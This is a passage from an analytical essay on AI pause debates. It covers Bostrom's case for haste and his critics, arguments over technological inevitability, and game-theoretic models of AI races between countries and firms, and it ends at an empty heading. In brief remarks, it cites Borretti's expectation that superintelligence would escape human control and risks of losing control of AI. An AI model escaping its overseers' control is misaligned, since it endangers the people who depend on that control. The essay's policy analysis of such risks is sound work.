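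A commenter on LessWrong objects that many items on the list describe a failed pause. A successful one, the commenter says, would also cover algorithms and would end when there was broad agreement that it was safe to continue. This reasonably answers the point about chips and algorithms, but campaigners can't be sure of getting the pause they ask for. Suppose a good one-year pause would cut the risk of extinction by three percentage points and a bad one would raise it by one. If the deaths during the delay count as much as 0.75 points of extinction risk, campaigners would need at least a 44% chance of getting the good version for the pause to be worthwhile.

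Bostrom agrees that even a failed campaign could do some good, for example by increasing funding for safety research. He says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

### What people want besides longer lives

In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, among the harshest critics of Bostrom's paper, objects above all to its exclusive focus on people alive today. Bostrom leaves the impersonal view for future work. Häggström calls this "a kind of deniability clause", which he thinks lets Bostrom publish a case for haste and then disown it when anyone calls it reckless.

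Bostrom replied to similar complaints on LessWrong that he wouldn't argue that the person-affecting view is correct, or that he would endorse it overall. He treats it as one part of a more complex morality, like one party in a parliament, and thinks it useful to work out what each party would want. That is a normal way to do philosophy, but another commenter, Oliver Habryka, notes that the paper often omits the condition that future people don't count. For instance, it calls surgery "the appropriate analogy" without that qualification. When a commenter predicted that people would quote the paper as a general argument for acceleration, Bostrom conceded that this was plausible.

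A different objection applies even if only existing people count. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, points out that people want more than healthy years for themselves. They want their children to be happy and the world to continue, and they want to live in a world they understand. Bostrom replies that concern for children favours a later launch, but concern for elderly parents favours an earlier one, so the two may roughly cancel out. He adds that AI could help people understand the world better. He leaves the wish for the world to continue to the separate analysis of existential risk.

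This last reply is weak. A grandfather who hopes that humanity will outlive him is an existing person, and extinction would defeat one of his strongest wishes. There is no obvious reason for a theory about the interests of existing people to exclude that wish.

Including concern for future generations could change the results a great deal. One commenter reran Bostrom's basic model on the assumption that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for future generations. With an initial extinction risk of 20% that falls by a tenth each year, the best delay grew from eight months to 11 years. Expected remaining life would fall from about 1,120 years to 1,008, while the chance of extinction would drop from roughly 19% to 6%. Anyone who cares even moderately about humanity's survival should find the longer delay well worth it.

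How much people care about future lives is less clear. Habryka says that voters and governments plan decades ahead on climate change and centuries ahead on nuclear waste. Bostrom answers that they spend far more on present citizens and leave large debts to later ones. Another commenter cites a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which people who were asked the question in its plainest form did "not find human extinction uniquely bad". This evidence shows that most people don't count future lives equally with present ones, but they might still give up some of their own life expectancy to prevent extinction.

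Häggström also complains that Bostrom never mentions consent. He wants a solid majority of the world's population to agree. He doesn't require everybody's permission, which would amount to a ban. Bostrom partly addresses this in his replies to Kulveit. He says that a patient normally makes the final decision about surgery, but someone can still analyse the risks to help her choose. He thinks the same kind of analysis is useful for AI, whoever ought to make the decision. He also expects that the actual decision won't be made in the most legitimate way.

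The analogy with surgery is weakest on consent, because a patient can refuse an operation but nobody could opt out of a launch that might kill everyone. Bostrom's own analysis implies that a healthy 20-year-old and a dying 80-year-old should want different launch dates. Lipsitch and Galvani object to dangerous pathogen experiments because a pandemic would reach people who never agreed to the risk, and the same objection applies to superintelligence.

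### How sure the benefits are

Many readers found the promise of 1,400 years arbitrary or far-fetched. Bostrom says he chose the number for illustration, and the simple model hardly depends on it. If a successful launch had only a 10% chance of bringing such long lives, and people otherwise lived 40 years as before, average life expectancy after success would be 176 years. The launch would still raise overall life expectancy at any risk below 77%. At a 1% chance, the threshold would be 25%. The results would be the same if everyone survived but only 10% or 1% of people could afford the treatment.

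A sceptic about life extension therefore gains little by arguing that it is merely unlikely. A stronger objection is that a small chance of an immense lifespan should not outweigh a large chance of an early death. Many people would agree with this objection, and Bostrom's model in which extra years have diminishing value only partly reflects their view.

If ordinary medicine or narrower AI tools could slow ageing, people would lose much less by waiting for superintelligence, and Bostrom agrees. In one of his examples, people become confident that a treatment will cut the rate of age-related decline by 90% within five years. They could then wait 50 years for safer AI with less risk of death than ten years of waiting carries now. A commenter objects that Bostrom never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is, although it could change his conclusions considerably. Bostrom answers that progress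 in longevity medicine has so far been slow, but that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up.

That possibility weakens the claim that we must choose between superintelligence soon and death for everyone now alive. Less general systems might help biologists without being able to take over the world. These systems might achieve less than superintelligence, but each treatment they produced would make it easier to wait for the rest.

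### Riches against extinction

Superintelligence could also make people much richer. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), Charles Jones considers a planner who decides how long to run an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries the same risk of extinction every year. According to Bostrom's summary, the best choice depends strongly on how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. The planner accepts much more risk if the AI also reduces deaths from other causes.

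To see why, suppose a year of life at today's income is worth ten points, and AI would raise incomes about a thousandfold, or ten doublings.

| How extra income loses value | Value of a year after AI | Highest acceptable risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling adds one point | 20 points | 50% |
| The first doubling adds one point, and each later one half as much as the one before | Almost 12 points | 17% |

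The acceptable risk is the level at which people can expect as many points with AI as without it. If incomes rose a millionfold instead, the acceptable risk would increase to 67% in the first row but stay at 17% in the second, where people who are already well off gain little from more money and no amount could add more than two points.

Extra years of life don't lose value in the same way. If AI also doubled the length of people's lives, the acceptable risk in the second row would rise from 17% to 58%. Argument B is therefore much more persuasive when the promised benefit is medicine rather than wealth, at least to people who are already well off. A family that can't afford enough food would value its first few doublings of income far more.

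### Does slowing AI kill people?

Slowing AI down can lead to deaths, as supporters of rapid development sometimes say, but only if the delayed AI would have saved people whom nothing else would have saved as soon. Existing tools would stay in use during a pause, so the lives at stake are those that only the next models could save, and nobody knows how many there are.

People would disagree about whether a death from waiting counts as much as a death from the technology even if the numbers were certain. One commenter on LessWrong argues that a pause would cause "grave harm" to billions by delaying medical progress. Another considers a late cure a forgone benefit rather than a harm. If a scientist retired a year before making a discovery, this commenter argues, nobody would accuse the scientist of harming the patients it would have saved. The first replies that holding a gun to a surgeon's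 head to prevent an operation would certainly be harmful.

A government that forbids a training run is more like the gunman than the retired scientist, because it stops people who want to go ahead. But an ordinary operation endangers only a patient who has agreed to it. If the operation might also kill everyone else in the hospital, stopping the surgeon could be right, even though the patient might die. And if causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one, that is a stronger objection to a company whose AI kills people than to a government that makes people wait for a cure.

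## What "inevitable" means and what supports it

A government that forbids a training run delays AI only if nobody else does a similar run at about the same time. Argument C, the argument from inevitability, is that somebody else would. But people who call a technology inevitable can mean several things, some much easier to defend than others. Mirror bacteria are a useful example because nobody has made them yet.

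| Claim | What it means for mirror bacteria | What would prove it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| It will exist some day | Somebody will make one, perhaps in 500 years | Nothing we could observe in our lifetimes, unless mirror bacteria turn out to be impossible |
| It will exist soon | Somebody will make one within 20 years | Twenty years without one |
| It will exist if research continues | Somebody will make one if biologists keep learning to build cells | Decades of such research without one |
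| It will take one particular form | Chemists won't stop at mirror-image drugs but will go on to whole cells | Chemists stop at the drugs |
| People will use it | Companies or armies will put the cells to work | The makers destroy the cells, and nobody makes more |
| No feasible choice could prevent it | No law, treaty or agreement among scientists could work | A ban that lasts |

A single laboratory deciding whether to abstain from making mirror bacteria needs to know whether others would make them about as soon. A treaty would bind those other laboratories too, so governments considering one need to know whether any feasible treaty could hold. Argument C defeats the case for a treaty only if none could.

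### From "some day" to "today"

In *On Inevitability*, Borretti (2026) points out that "inevitable" covers the whole future of humanity, and that almost anything will happen in that much time. In his example, someone argues that humans probably won't be the dominant intelligence a million years from now, so we should build superintelligent AI today. Borretti calls this a fallacy and compares it to saying, "I'm going to die someday, so why not today?"

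A dangerous technology can be practically certain to arrive eventually even if most people alive today will probably never see it. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance each year that somebody builds it. The chance that somebody builds it is then about 8% over 80 years, 63% over 1,000 years and more than 99.99% over 10,000 years.

Bostrom's "technological completion conjecture", from his 2009 paper *The Future of Humanity*, holds that if scientific and technological development doesn't effectively stop, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them. It doesn't predict when people will obtain these capabilities, in what order, or who will get them first. It also concerns broad capabilities rather than particular machines.

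Banning a single technology while the rest of science continues doesn't stop development as a whole, so the conjecture still applies and implies that the ban will eventually fail. This is plausible if the yearly chance of failure stays the same or grows, for instance because better tools make the technology easier to build. It is less plausible if institutions become better at enforcing the ban. If the 0.1% yearly chance halved every century, the chance that anyone ever built the technology would be only about 18%.

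Barnett and colleagues believe that civilisation's course is fixed "to a first approximation". They don't commit Borretti's fallacy, because their case for hurrying rests on argument B. Someone who rejects argument B can accept their view of history and still want to wait.

### Independent inventors

Much of the evidence for inevitability consists of inventions that several people made independently. Ogburn and Thomas (1922), in *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, listed 148 of them. Kelly (2010) quotes their example of the electric railway, which at least six men claimed to have invented. Ogburn and Thomas asked, "Given the railroad and electric motors, is not the electric railroad inevitable?" This makes inevitability conditional on railways and motors, which somebody had to build first.

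Barnett and colleagues add several cases. Charles Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France discovered the same way of making aluminium in 1886. Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany both ran jet engines in the spring of 1937. On 14 February 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones.

The sociologist Robert Merton went further in *Singletons and multiples in scientific discovery* (1961), arguing that independent discovery by several people is the normal pattern and that discoveries with only one discoverer need a special explanation. One of his reasons, as Brooke summarises it, is that scientists worry so much about priority because they know that others may make the same discovery first. Once somebody has published, the rivals stop, so a discovery that appears to have one discoverer may be one that others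 were about to make.

It is easier to assume that such rivals exist than to name them. If Charles Darwin had not published the theory of natural selection, Alfred Russel Wallace would have, since he had worked it out independently. *Progression of the Inevitable* suggests that without either man somebody else would have found it, "perhaps Jean-Baptiste Lamarck". But Lamarck died in 1829, almost 30 years before Darwin and Wallace announced their theory.

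More systematic evidence is mixed. In *Is Science Inevitable?*, Li, Lin and Wu (2025) searched more than 40 million journal articles for papers that independently displaced the same earlier work, meaning that later authors cited the new papers in its place. The results support Merton's view that discoveries depend more on historical circumstances than on individual genius. But they don't fit his statistical model, in which repeated discoveries are spread fairly evenly, because a few discoveries have many independent discoverers while most have few.

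In *How common is independent discovery?*, Clancy describes a study of structural biology, the field that works out the shapes of proteins. Researchers there normally deposit their results in a shared database before publication, so the economists Hill and Stein could see when two teams had been working on the same protein. They found this for only 2.9% of proteins.

If rival teams have one year to finish before the first team publishes, and their chance of finishing stays at 2.9% a year, then without the first team the world would wait about 34 years on average for the same result. The true wait would probably be much shorter, because scientists tend to avoid a protein when they know a rival is working on it, and some would take it up if the rival left. Still, a low rate of duplication is a reason to doubt that another team is always a few months behind.

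Frontier AI looks more like the crowded problems Li and colleagues found. Borretti notes that the leading companies have adopted the same methods in the same years, partly because researchers move between them. If one company had closed in 2023, another would probably have built a similar model soon after. But these companies share staff and ideas, so they aren't independent in the way Hall and Héroult were, and a rule that covered all of them could slow the whole field.

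Lists of inventions also leave out everything that nobody invented. If 100 possible inventions had an average of one inventor each, distributed purely by chance, about 37 would have no inventor, 37 would have one and 26 would have two or more. A historian would know of only the 63 that were invented, find that about four in ten had more than one inventor, and might conclude that inventions are inevitable, even though more than a third of the possible ones never appeared.

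Independent invention shows that the world can do without a particular inventor, but not that it would get the invention without money, customers or public support. The ferret experiments with H5N1 are an example. Fouchier's and Kawaoka's teams each produced a virus that could spread between mammals, so neither team was indispensable. But both had funding from the American government, which could have affected both projects by refusing to fund such work.

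Merton's own statement of the theory allows for this. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), he wrote that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" when the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators focus on the problem. Funders and governments influence how many investigators do so.

### A fixed order of inventions

Technological determinism, which goes beyond the claim that inventors are replaceable, is the thesis that technology develops by its own logic and shapes society more than society shapes it. The economist Robert Heilbroner examined both parts of this thesis in *Do Machines Make History?* (1967). He started from Karl Marx's remark that the hand-mill gives you a society with the feudal lord, and the steam-mill one with the industrial capitalist.

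Heilbroner thought productive technology follows a fixed sequence, and he gave three pieces of evidence. Different people often invent the same thing at about the same time. Technology advances in small steps; for example, nobody tried to get power from the atom in 1700. Scientists can predict in general terms what will be possible in 25 or even 50 years.

He explained the sequence with two limits. People can't apply knowledge they don't have, and they need industries that can make the parts. Hero of Alexandria built a steam-driven toy in antiquity, but a useful steam engine required large, accurate iron cylinders. Even James Watt and Matthew Boulton had trouble getting the piston to fit.

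Barnett and colleagues call this sequence the "tech tree". For example, nobody could have invented the telescope before learning to grind lenses. They also compare the Aztecs with the Spanish, whose societies had developed separately for over 10,000 years. Both had irrigation, money, monumental buildings, tax officials and professional armies. They think these similarities suggest there is often only one efficient way to solve a problem.

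This is good evidence that technologies come in a certain order, but not that every society will go through the whole sequence. For example, Mesoamerican craftsmen put wheels on small clay figures, but nobody there seems to have used wheeled carts, probably because carts were of little use without animals to pull them.

Heilbroner similarly limited his sequence to societies that wanted to develop productive technology, and he knew that many had not. Manufacturers in France and later England tried making goods from interchangeable parts, but the method did not catch on because governments took little interest and demand was too low. It succeeded in the United States, where the government supported it and labour was expensive.

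Heilbroner was more cautious about the effects of technology on society. He noted that the Soviet Union had much the same factories as the United States but a different political system, so he thought Marx should have written that the steam-mill gives you the industrial manager. He settled on "soft determinism", in which technology strongly influences how people organise work but doesn't fix their politics. He also thought determinism was mainly a problem of his own era, when economies had set off rapid technical change but had only rudimentary means of controlling it. On this account, technology seems unstoppable partly because institutions are weak, and people can strengthen institutions.

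The political theorist Langdon Winner also took seriously the idea that technology can escape human control. But he compared people to sleepwalkers who let new technologies rearrange their lives without thinking about it. Sleepwalkers can wake up, so Winner was criticizing fatalism as well as explaining it.

Historians' most successful argument against determinism is that a technology need not take one particular form. *Technological inevitability* (2008) cites Thomas Hughes's history of electric power, which shows that engineers could have turned the same scientific discoveries into several different kinds of machines and systems. According to MIT Technology Review's *Prophets of Inevitability*, household refrigerators run on electricity instead of gas because of the power industry's influence over consumers decades ago. But gas refrigerators would also have kept food cold. For a dangerous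 technology, a choice of designs matters only if some are much safer than others.

### What competition selects

Allan Dafoe, who heads frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, has tried to reconcile determinists with their critics. He published his theory in 2015 and explained it in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. Dafoe noticed that scholars who study daily decisions usually find that people had choices, while those who study centuries find patterns that nobody seems to have chosen. He thinks both can be right, just as an expert on wind can explain the ripples on the sea without disproving that the moon causes the tides.

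In Dafoe's theory, military and economic competition drives the long-run patterns, and technology only makes them possible. A country can ignore a new technology for a while, but if a rival adopts it and becomes richer or stronger, the country must adopt it too or risk losing its resources to the rival.

His main example is Japan. By his account, the Tokugawa shoguns gathered the country's gunsmiths in one place and paid them not to make guns, and Japan did without firearms for roughly 200 years. In 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with steamships and cannon to demand trade. The old government fell within 15 years, and the new one set out to learn everything it could about Western industry.

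Japan's example supports Dafoe's claim that competition can end a society's choice. But the choice lasted about two centuries, partly because Japan is an island, and it ended because another country already had steamships. If every country strong enough to threaten Japan had also given up steamships, none would have come to Japan. The example is therefore better evidence against abstaining alone than against an agreement among all the leading powers.

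Patterns in long-run history can't show that a 20-year delay is impossible. A historian who studies a thousand years of technology might not notice whether a machine arrived in 2030 or 2050, but those 20 years could matter a great deal to researchers trying to make the machine safe.

Competition also favours only technologies that benefit whoever adopts them. Barnett and colleagues accept this limit and think efforts to prevent a technology will fail when it offers "quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages". Countries could restrict nuclear power because coal and gas also generate electricity, but nuclear weapons have no substitute. They call human cloning an apparent counterexample, but add that it would take decades or centuries to bring a competitive advantage and has been feasible for only about one generation.

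That explanation of cloning is reasonable, but it makes their theory hard to test. If failed bans confirm the theory and lasting ones are treated as too recent to count, no historical record could refute it. They would have to say how long a ban must last to change their minds.

By their own standard, the most dangerous biology is not inevitable. An army that released a highly contagious influenza virus would soon infect its own soldiers, and a mirror bacterium that could infect anyone would be no better as a weapon. Some researchers could still gain knowledge or prestige from such work, and a terrorist might not care about the consequences. But there is no large market for these organisms, and a country that did without them would not fall behind economically.

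AI fits the theory much better, because it could raise productivity in almost every industry. Barnett and colleagues compare a person with a better vacuum cleaner, who still has to be in the room, with a thousand robots that can clean a thousand rooms without anyone there. They conclude that AI able to replace workers will eventually beat AI that only assists them.

The example explains why companies would want such robots, but the law doesn't always allow what would give companies a competitive advantage. A country that required a doctor to approve every prescription would preserve some demand for AI that assists doctors, even if a fully automatic service were cheaper. Drago, replying to the essay, argues that people can deliberately develop some technologies ahead of others. Dafoe sees the appeal of this idea and notes that somebody could have invented the seat belt before the car. But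 he warns that it is hard to find two technical paths that would both work, and even harder to predict which would have better consequences.

Borretti makes a more basic objection. He expects superintelligence to escape human control, so its builders would not benefit from the economic growth it brought. If he is right, the United States and China would both gain by stopping. Dafoe's mechanism could still keep them building it if their leaders disagreed about the danger or each feared the other would continue in secret.

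### One inventor or a national budget

Bell and Gray could each develop a telephone with modest resources, but a frontier training run requires huge numbers of specialised chips, a lot of electricity and scarce experts. Borretti counts only two frontier companies, both in the same city, and asks, "How can the inevitable be so centralized?" His count is too low. Epoch AI's figure of five labs at the frontier of AI computing in late 2025 is more realistic, but five is still a small number for a government to watch.

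Concentration makes it easier to stop frontier AI, at least for a time. Barnett and colleagues estimate from chip sales that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 became available only around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022. They take this as a sign that inventions follow quickly once the conditions are right. The timing also shows how much inventions depend on those conditions, which here included years of spending on chips by companies that expected to profit from them.

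Cost may not remain an obstacle. Suppose a training run costs $1 billion, and the cost of repeating it halves every year. After ten years it would cost about $1 million, and thousands of companies and universities could afford it. Dafoe makes a similar point about AI's history. Some of the main ideas behind neural networks, the type of program that today's AI is based on, had little effect until computing became cheap. Once any doctoral student could afford to experiment, somebody was almost bound to discover what neural networks could do.

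A halt that applied only to the largest training runs would therefore gain time, but the obstacles for everyone else would keep shrinking. How much time would depend on whether chip-making and research into more efficient methods also slowed. Training costs are falling partly because of the same investment that a halt would reduce.

For an enhanced pathogen, cost is a much weaker barrier. A small team with a suitable laboratory could do the work, and scientists have already published some of the methods. No government could monitor every such team as easily as it could monitor five AI companies. But most of this research depends on grants, and few private investors would replace that money. Some laboratory could plausibly make a dangerous virus, but it is harder to show that one would do so as soon if the main public funders refused to pay.

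Mirror bacteria are further off. The RAND estimate of 10 to 30 years assumes progress on both mirror molecules and artificial cells, so a decision not to combine the two could prevent mirror bacteria before anyone had the skills to make them. If research on both continued, the final step of combining them would probably become cheaper, and a ban on that step alone would become harder to enforce.

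### Choices that become harder

Hughes proposed a middle position between determinism and free choice, which he called technological momentum. People can still decide what form a young technology takes and how much to use it. As it grows, companies invest in equipment, workers learn specialised skills, and other parts of society come to depend on it. Changing course then becomes harder and harder, though it may remain possible.

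American cities are an example. A town with few cars can still choose to build tram lines and put houses close to shops. Once most people live in distant suburbs, a mayor who wants fewer cars has to offer them another way to get to work. The town's earlier decisions limit what the mayor can do, even though no law of engineering forced the town to spread out.

Dafoe mentions a case from Hughes in which strong outside pressure overcame momentum. Britain had many small, local power stations, which Hughes thought suited the country's preference for local control. Momentum had preserved this system for decades, but the First World War exposed how inefficient it was, and in 1926 Parliament created a central board to build a national grid.

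By this measure, frontier AI already has a lot of momentum. Companies have built data centres, lenders expect repayment, and customers have reorganised their work around the models. But chips become outdated within a few years, so companies must keep deciding whether to replace them, and the money spent on the old ones is gone either way. A government could stop approving new data centres while leaving existing models in use, which would cost customers much less than switching everything off.

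Mirror life has almost no momentum, because no industry depends on it. Deciding against it is therefore easy now, but nobody can yet observe the danger directly. David Collingridge, who studied technology policy, described this dilemma in 1980. People can change a technology most easily when they know least about its effects, and by the time they know more, it has become difficult to change. Waiting for proof of harm therefore also has an opportunity cost, because it uses up the period when prevention is easiest.

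### Confident forecasts

Someone can be very confident that an event will happen without believing that it must. A woman who has lived in the same house for 40 years will almost certainly still live there next week, but nothing prevents her from moving. Likewise, someone may be nearly sure that governments won't stop AI and still believe that they could.

Borretti suggests attaching a number of years to every claim of inevitability, so that "5-inevitable" means inevitable within five years. This prevents people from treating something that will happen some day as if it were about to happen, but the date doesn't show what the forecaster assumes about human choices. A forecast that assumes nobody will deliberately slow development can't be evidence that a slowdown would fail.

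Suppose a forecaster gives superintelligence an 80% chance of arriving by 2030 if there is no deliberate slowdown, and a 20% chance if there is one. If she thinks a slowdown has a 30% chance of happening, her overall forecast is 62%. If she loses faith in governments and lowers that chance to 5%, her forecast rises to 77%, although she has learned nothing new about the technology. In both cases she believes a slowdown would cut the chance of superintelligence from 80% to 20%, and a government needs to know that difference when it decides whether to act.

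## When rivalry pushes everyone to continue

A government may refuse to begin a slowdown that it knows would make everyone safer, because a rival might use the time to get ahead. This is an example of race dynamics, the pressure on rivals to move faster or take more risk because others may overtake them. Arguments for inevitability most often rest on this pressure, which could lead rivals to build a technology that none of them wants. The strength of the pressure depends on how the danger compares with the benefit of winning.

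### A game for two countries

Two countries each choose whether to race towards a powerful AI or to pause. A country that races alone wins a prize worth 100, and the other falls behind and loses 100. If both race, they split the prize and get 50 each. Whenever at least one of them races, there is a probability *p* of a catastrophe that costs each country another 1,000. If both pause, both get 0. The game is the same for both, so the table shows the average result for only one of them:

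| Country | Rival | Result | *p* = 3% | *p* = 7% | *p* = 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pauses | Pauses | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Races | Pauses | 100 − 1,000*p* | 70 | 30 | −50 |
| Races | Races | 50 − 1,000*p* | 20 | −20 | −100 |
| Pauses | Races | −100 − 1,000*p* | −130 | −170 | −250 |

At 3%, both countries gain from a race, and neither wants a treaty to stop it.

At 7%, the two countries face a prisoner's dilemma. Both would prefer a joint pause to a joint race, but if the rival pauses, a country gets 30 by racing. If the rival races, the country loses 20 by racing and 170 by pausing. Each country therefore races whatever it expects the other to do.

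At 15%, even a country that races alone loses 50 on average, so a country that trusts its rival to pause will pause too. If it expects the rival to race, it will still race, because it would lose 100 by racing and 250 by pausing. Game theorists call this an assurance game or a stag hunt.

The boundaries follow from the prize, *W*, and the loss from a catastrophe, *D*. A joint race is better than a joint pause if *W*/2 exceeds *pD*, so *p* must be below *W*/(2*D*), or 5%. Racing against a rival that pauses is worthwhile if *W* exceeds *pD*, so *p* must be below *W*/*D*, or 10%. The race is a prisoner's dilemma when *p* is between 5% and 10%.

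The loss from falling behind appears in neither formula, but it affects how sure a country must be that its rival will pause before it should do the same. At a 15% risk, a country should pause if it is more than 75% sure that its rival will. If the loss from falling behind were 400 instead of 100, the country would have to be more than 90% sure.

The game also assumes that a second racer adds no danger. If a second racer added more than 15 percentage points to the probability of catastrophe, a country would do better to pause even while its rival raced.

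Argument C, the argument from inevitability, is strongest in the prisoner's dilemma, where a country is right to expect its rival to race and gains nothing by pausing alone. Only something that changes the payoffs, such as a treaty with penalties, can help. In the assurance game, the belief that others will go ahead can be self-fulfilling, because both countries race if they both believe it and pause if neither does.

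### How bad is catastrophe, and for whom?

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), a philosophy teacher's post on LessWrong, analyses nearly the same game. There, a catastrophe also destroys the prize, so the upper boundary is *W*/(*W* + *D*). A joint pause is stable at any risk above 10% if catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, and at any risk above 1% if it is 99 times as bad.

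A commenter objected that a leader might see winning as the difference between dying of old age and living almost forever. If the prize is as large as the loss, the boundary rises to 50%. The people most convinced by argument B, that delay means forgoing benefits, will therefore be the hardest to persuade to join a pause.

Companies may also ignore most of the harm a catastrophe would do to other people. If a company therefore values a catastrophe at −500, its boundaries are 10% and 20%. At a 15% risk, it is in a prisoner's dilemma, while a government that counts the full loss of 1,000 is in an assurance game.

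Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the race between states is a trust dilemma, also called an assurance game. People who want the United States to race usually assume that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that states care most about survival. Katzke and Futerman reply that if those assumptions are true, a race would be extremely dangerous, because it would raise the risk of both war between great powers and loss of control of the AI.

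Some developers describe their own position similarly. In January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor joined it, and he answered, "I think so" (quoted in Fudenberg and Koh, *Racing to Ruin*, 2026). Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but called an enforceable agreement very hard to reach. These answers are weak evidence, since an executive who planned to break the agreement could say the same.

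### Safety traded for speed

In the two-country game the risk of racing is fixed, but real developers can also choose how many precautions to take. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this choice. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. If the winner's safety level is 0.8, the chance of disaster is 20%.

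A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 1, the team thinks losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster.

If nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, each of the *n* teams chooses a safety level of *μ*/(*en*), or 1 if that is smaller. With two teams, full enmity and a *μ* of 1, safety is 0.5. The formulas give these chances of disaster when *μ* is 1:

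| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More teams usually increase the danger, because a team's own carelessness matters only if that team wins. Each of five equal teams has only a one-in-five chance of winning, so it has less reason to be careful. Enmity between teams also increases the danger because it makes losing worse.

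Surprisingly, teams take more care when they know nothing about anyone's capabilities, because they can't tell when they are in a close race. When teams know everyone's capabilities, a leader with a large lead can take precautions, but one with a close rival has to take risks to stay ahead.

Adding teams can instead lower the risk if capability matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. At an enmity of 0.5 and a *μ* of 5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to 1.3%.

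Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, qualify the result about information. States compete less when they learn they are far apart and more when they learn they are close, so information can increase or reduce competition overall.

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the first AI built determines the whole outcome, that only the winner's precautions matter, and that no team can stay out of the race or respond to what another does. They also assume that a disaster is never worse than losing to a hated rival. These assumptions exclude the cases in which a pause is most attractive, so the model can explain why racers take fewer precautions but can't show that a race is unavoidable.

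In a more recent model, firms divide their resources between speed and safety. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that splitting an industry among more firms shifts its resources towards speed. When the number of firms exceeds a critical level, they race even though they expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off.

### When self-interest favours a moratorium

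RAND's model, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, has two countries choose between normal and accelerated development. Each has an even chance of being first if they choose the same pace. If only one accelerates, the cautious country's chance drops to *x*. The first country gets *A*, the second gets *B*, and acceleration by either imposes a cost *c* on both. The result is a prisoner's dilemma if

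(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*

and a coordination game, with the same structure as the assurance game, if the cost is larger. Suppose being first is worth 100 and being second 20. If caution reduces a country's chance of being first to 30%, accelerating gains it 16, so a shared cost of 17 would make cooperation possible. If caution reduces the chance only to 45%, a cost of 5 would be enough. A large prize therefore doesn't produce a dangerous race by itself, because haste must also improve the odds of winning it.

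Abraham and colleagues also model a version in which countries choose again in each round until somebody builds AGI. Cooperation is easier if careful development is profitable in the meantime and AGI still seems far away, because a country that cheats then loses more years of benefits. Cooperation also requires each country to be able to detect cheating. In both versions AGI is certain to arrive, so the model is about how to build it rather than whether to.

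Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, apply similar reasoning to a moratorium on superintelligence. A leading country and a lagging one each choose to race, with a 15% risk of catastrophe if they win, or to pause, with none. A safe win is worth 1, and a catastrophe costs both countries *C*. The winner's advantage, *W*, is 1 if the loser gets nothing and smaller if the loser shares some of the benefits. A country whose rival pauses should pause too if

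*C* ≥ (*W*/0.15) × (1 − e^(−0.15/*σ*)) × *q* − 1

Here *q* is the rival's chance of winning if both make the same choice, and *σ* is what Roussel and colleagues call technological uncertainty. A similar formula gives the higher cost at which a country should pause even if its rival races. For two equally capable countries, the thresholds are:

| Winner's advantage | Uncertainty *σ* | Pause if the rival pauses | Pause even if the rival races |
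|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | *C* above 1.6 | *C* above 8.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | *C* above 0.8 | *C* above 2.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | *C* above 0.8 | *C* above 5.9 |

In the first row, both countries race if catastrophe is less than 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. Between 1.6 and 8.9, they need trust to pause, and above 8.9 both pause even without it. More uncertainty or a smaller advantage for the winner widens the range in which a moratorium is stable.

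If one country is well ahead, the laggard may be what prevents a pause. Suppose the leader has an 88% chance of winning an equal contest, *C* is 3 and the other values are those in the first row. The leader should pause even if the laggard races, because it will probably win anyway. But the laggard should race, because cutting corners is its best chance of catching up. The laggard would join the pause only if *C* rose above about 3.6.

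In Roussel and colleagues' formulas, *σ* affects how much cutting corners helps a country win. If a country races while an equal rival pauses, its chance of winning rises from 50% to 82% when *σ* is 0.1, but only to 68% when *σ* is 0.2. They interpret *σ* as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but the two countries' chances of winning always add up to 100%, so one of them always builds it.

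In the game with the prize of 100, though, doubt about feasibility leaves the boundaries at 5% and 10%. If superintelligence has only a 50% chance of being possible, the expected prize and the expected catastrophe both halve. The doubt favours a pause only if racing is itself expensive, since a country may then spend heavily on something that can't work.

In the model, a moratorium is also perfectly safe and still ends with one country winning. This makes pausing look better than it would if the pause could fail or last forever. Each country is a single decision-maker that chooses once, and there are only two players because few countries have the necessary computing power and talent. Roussel and colleagues expect more players would make a moratorium harder.

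They think governments increasingly see *C* as high, and cite expert warnings, opinion polls and the 28 countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks in 2023. These show growing concern. But a country gives up very little by signing a declaration, so this evidence doesn't show that any government thinks a catastrophe would be bad enough to outweigh the prize.

### Watching rivals and responding to them

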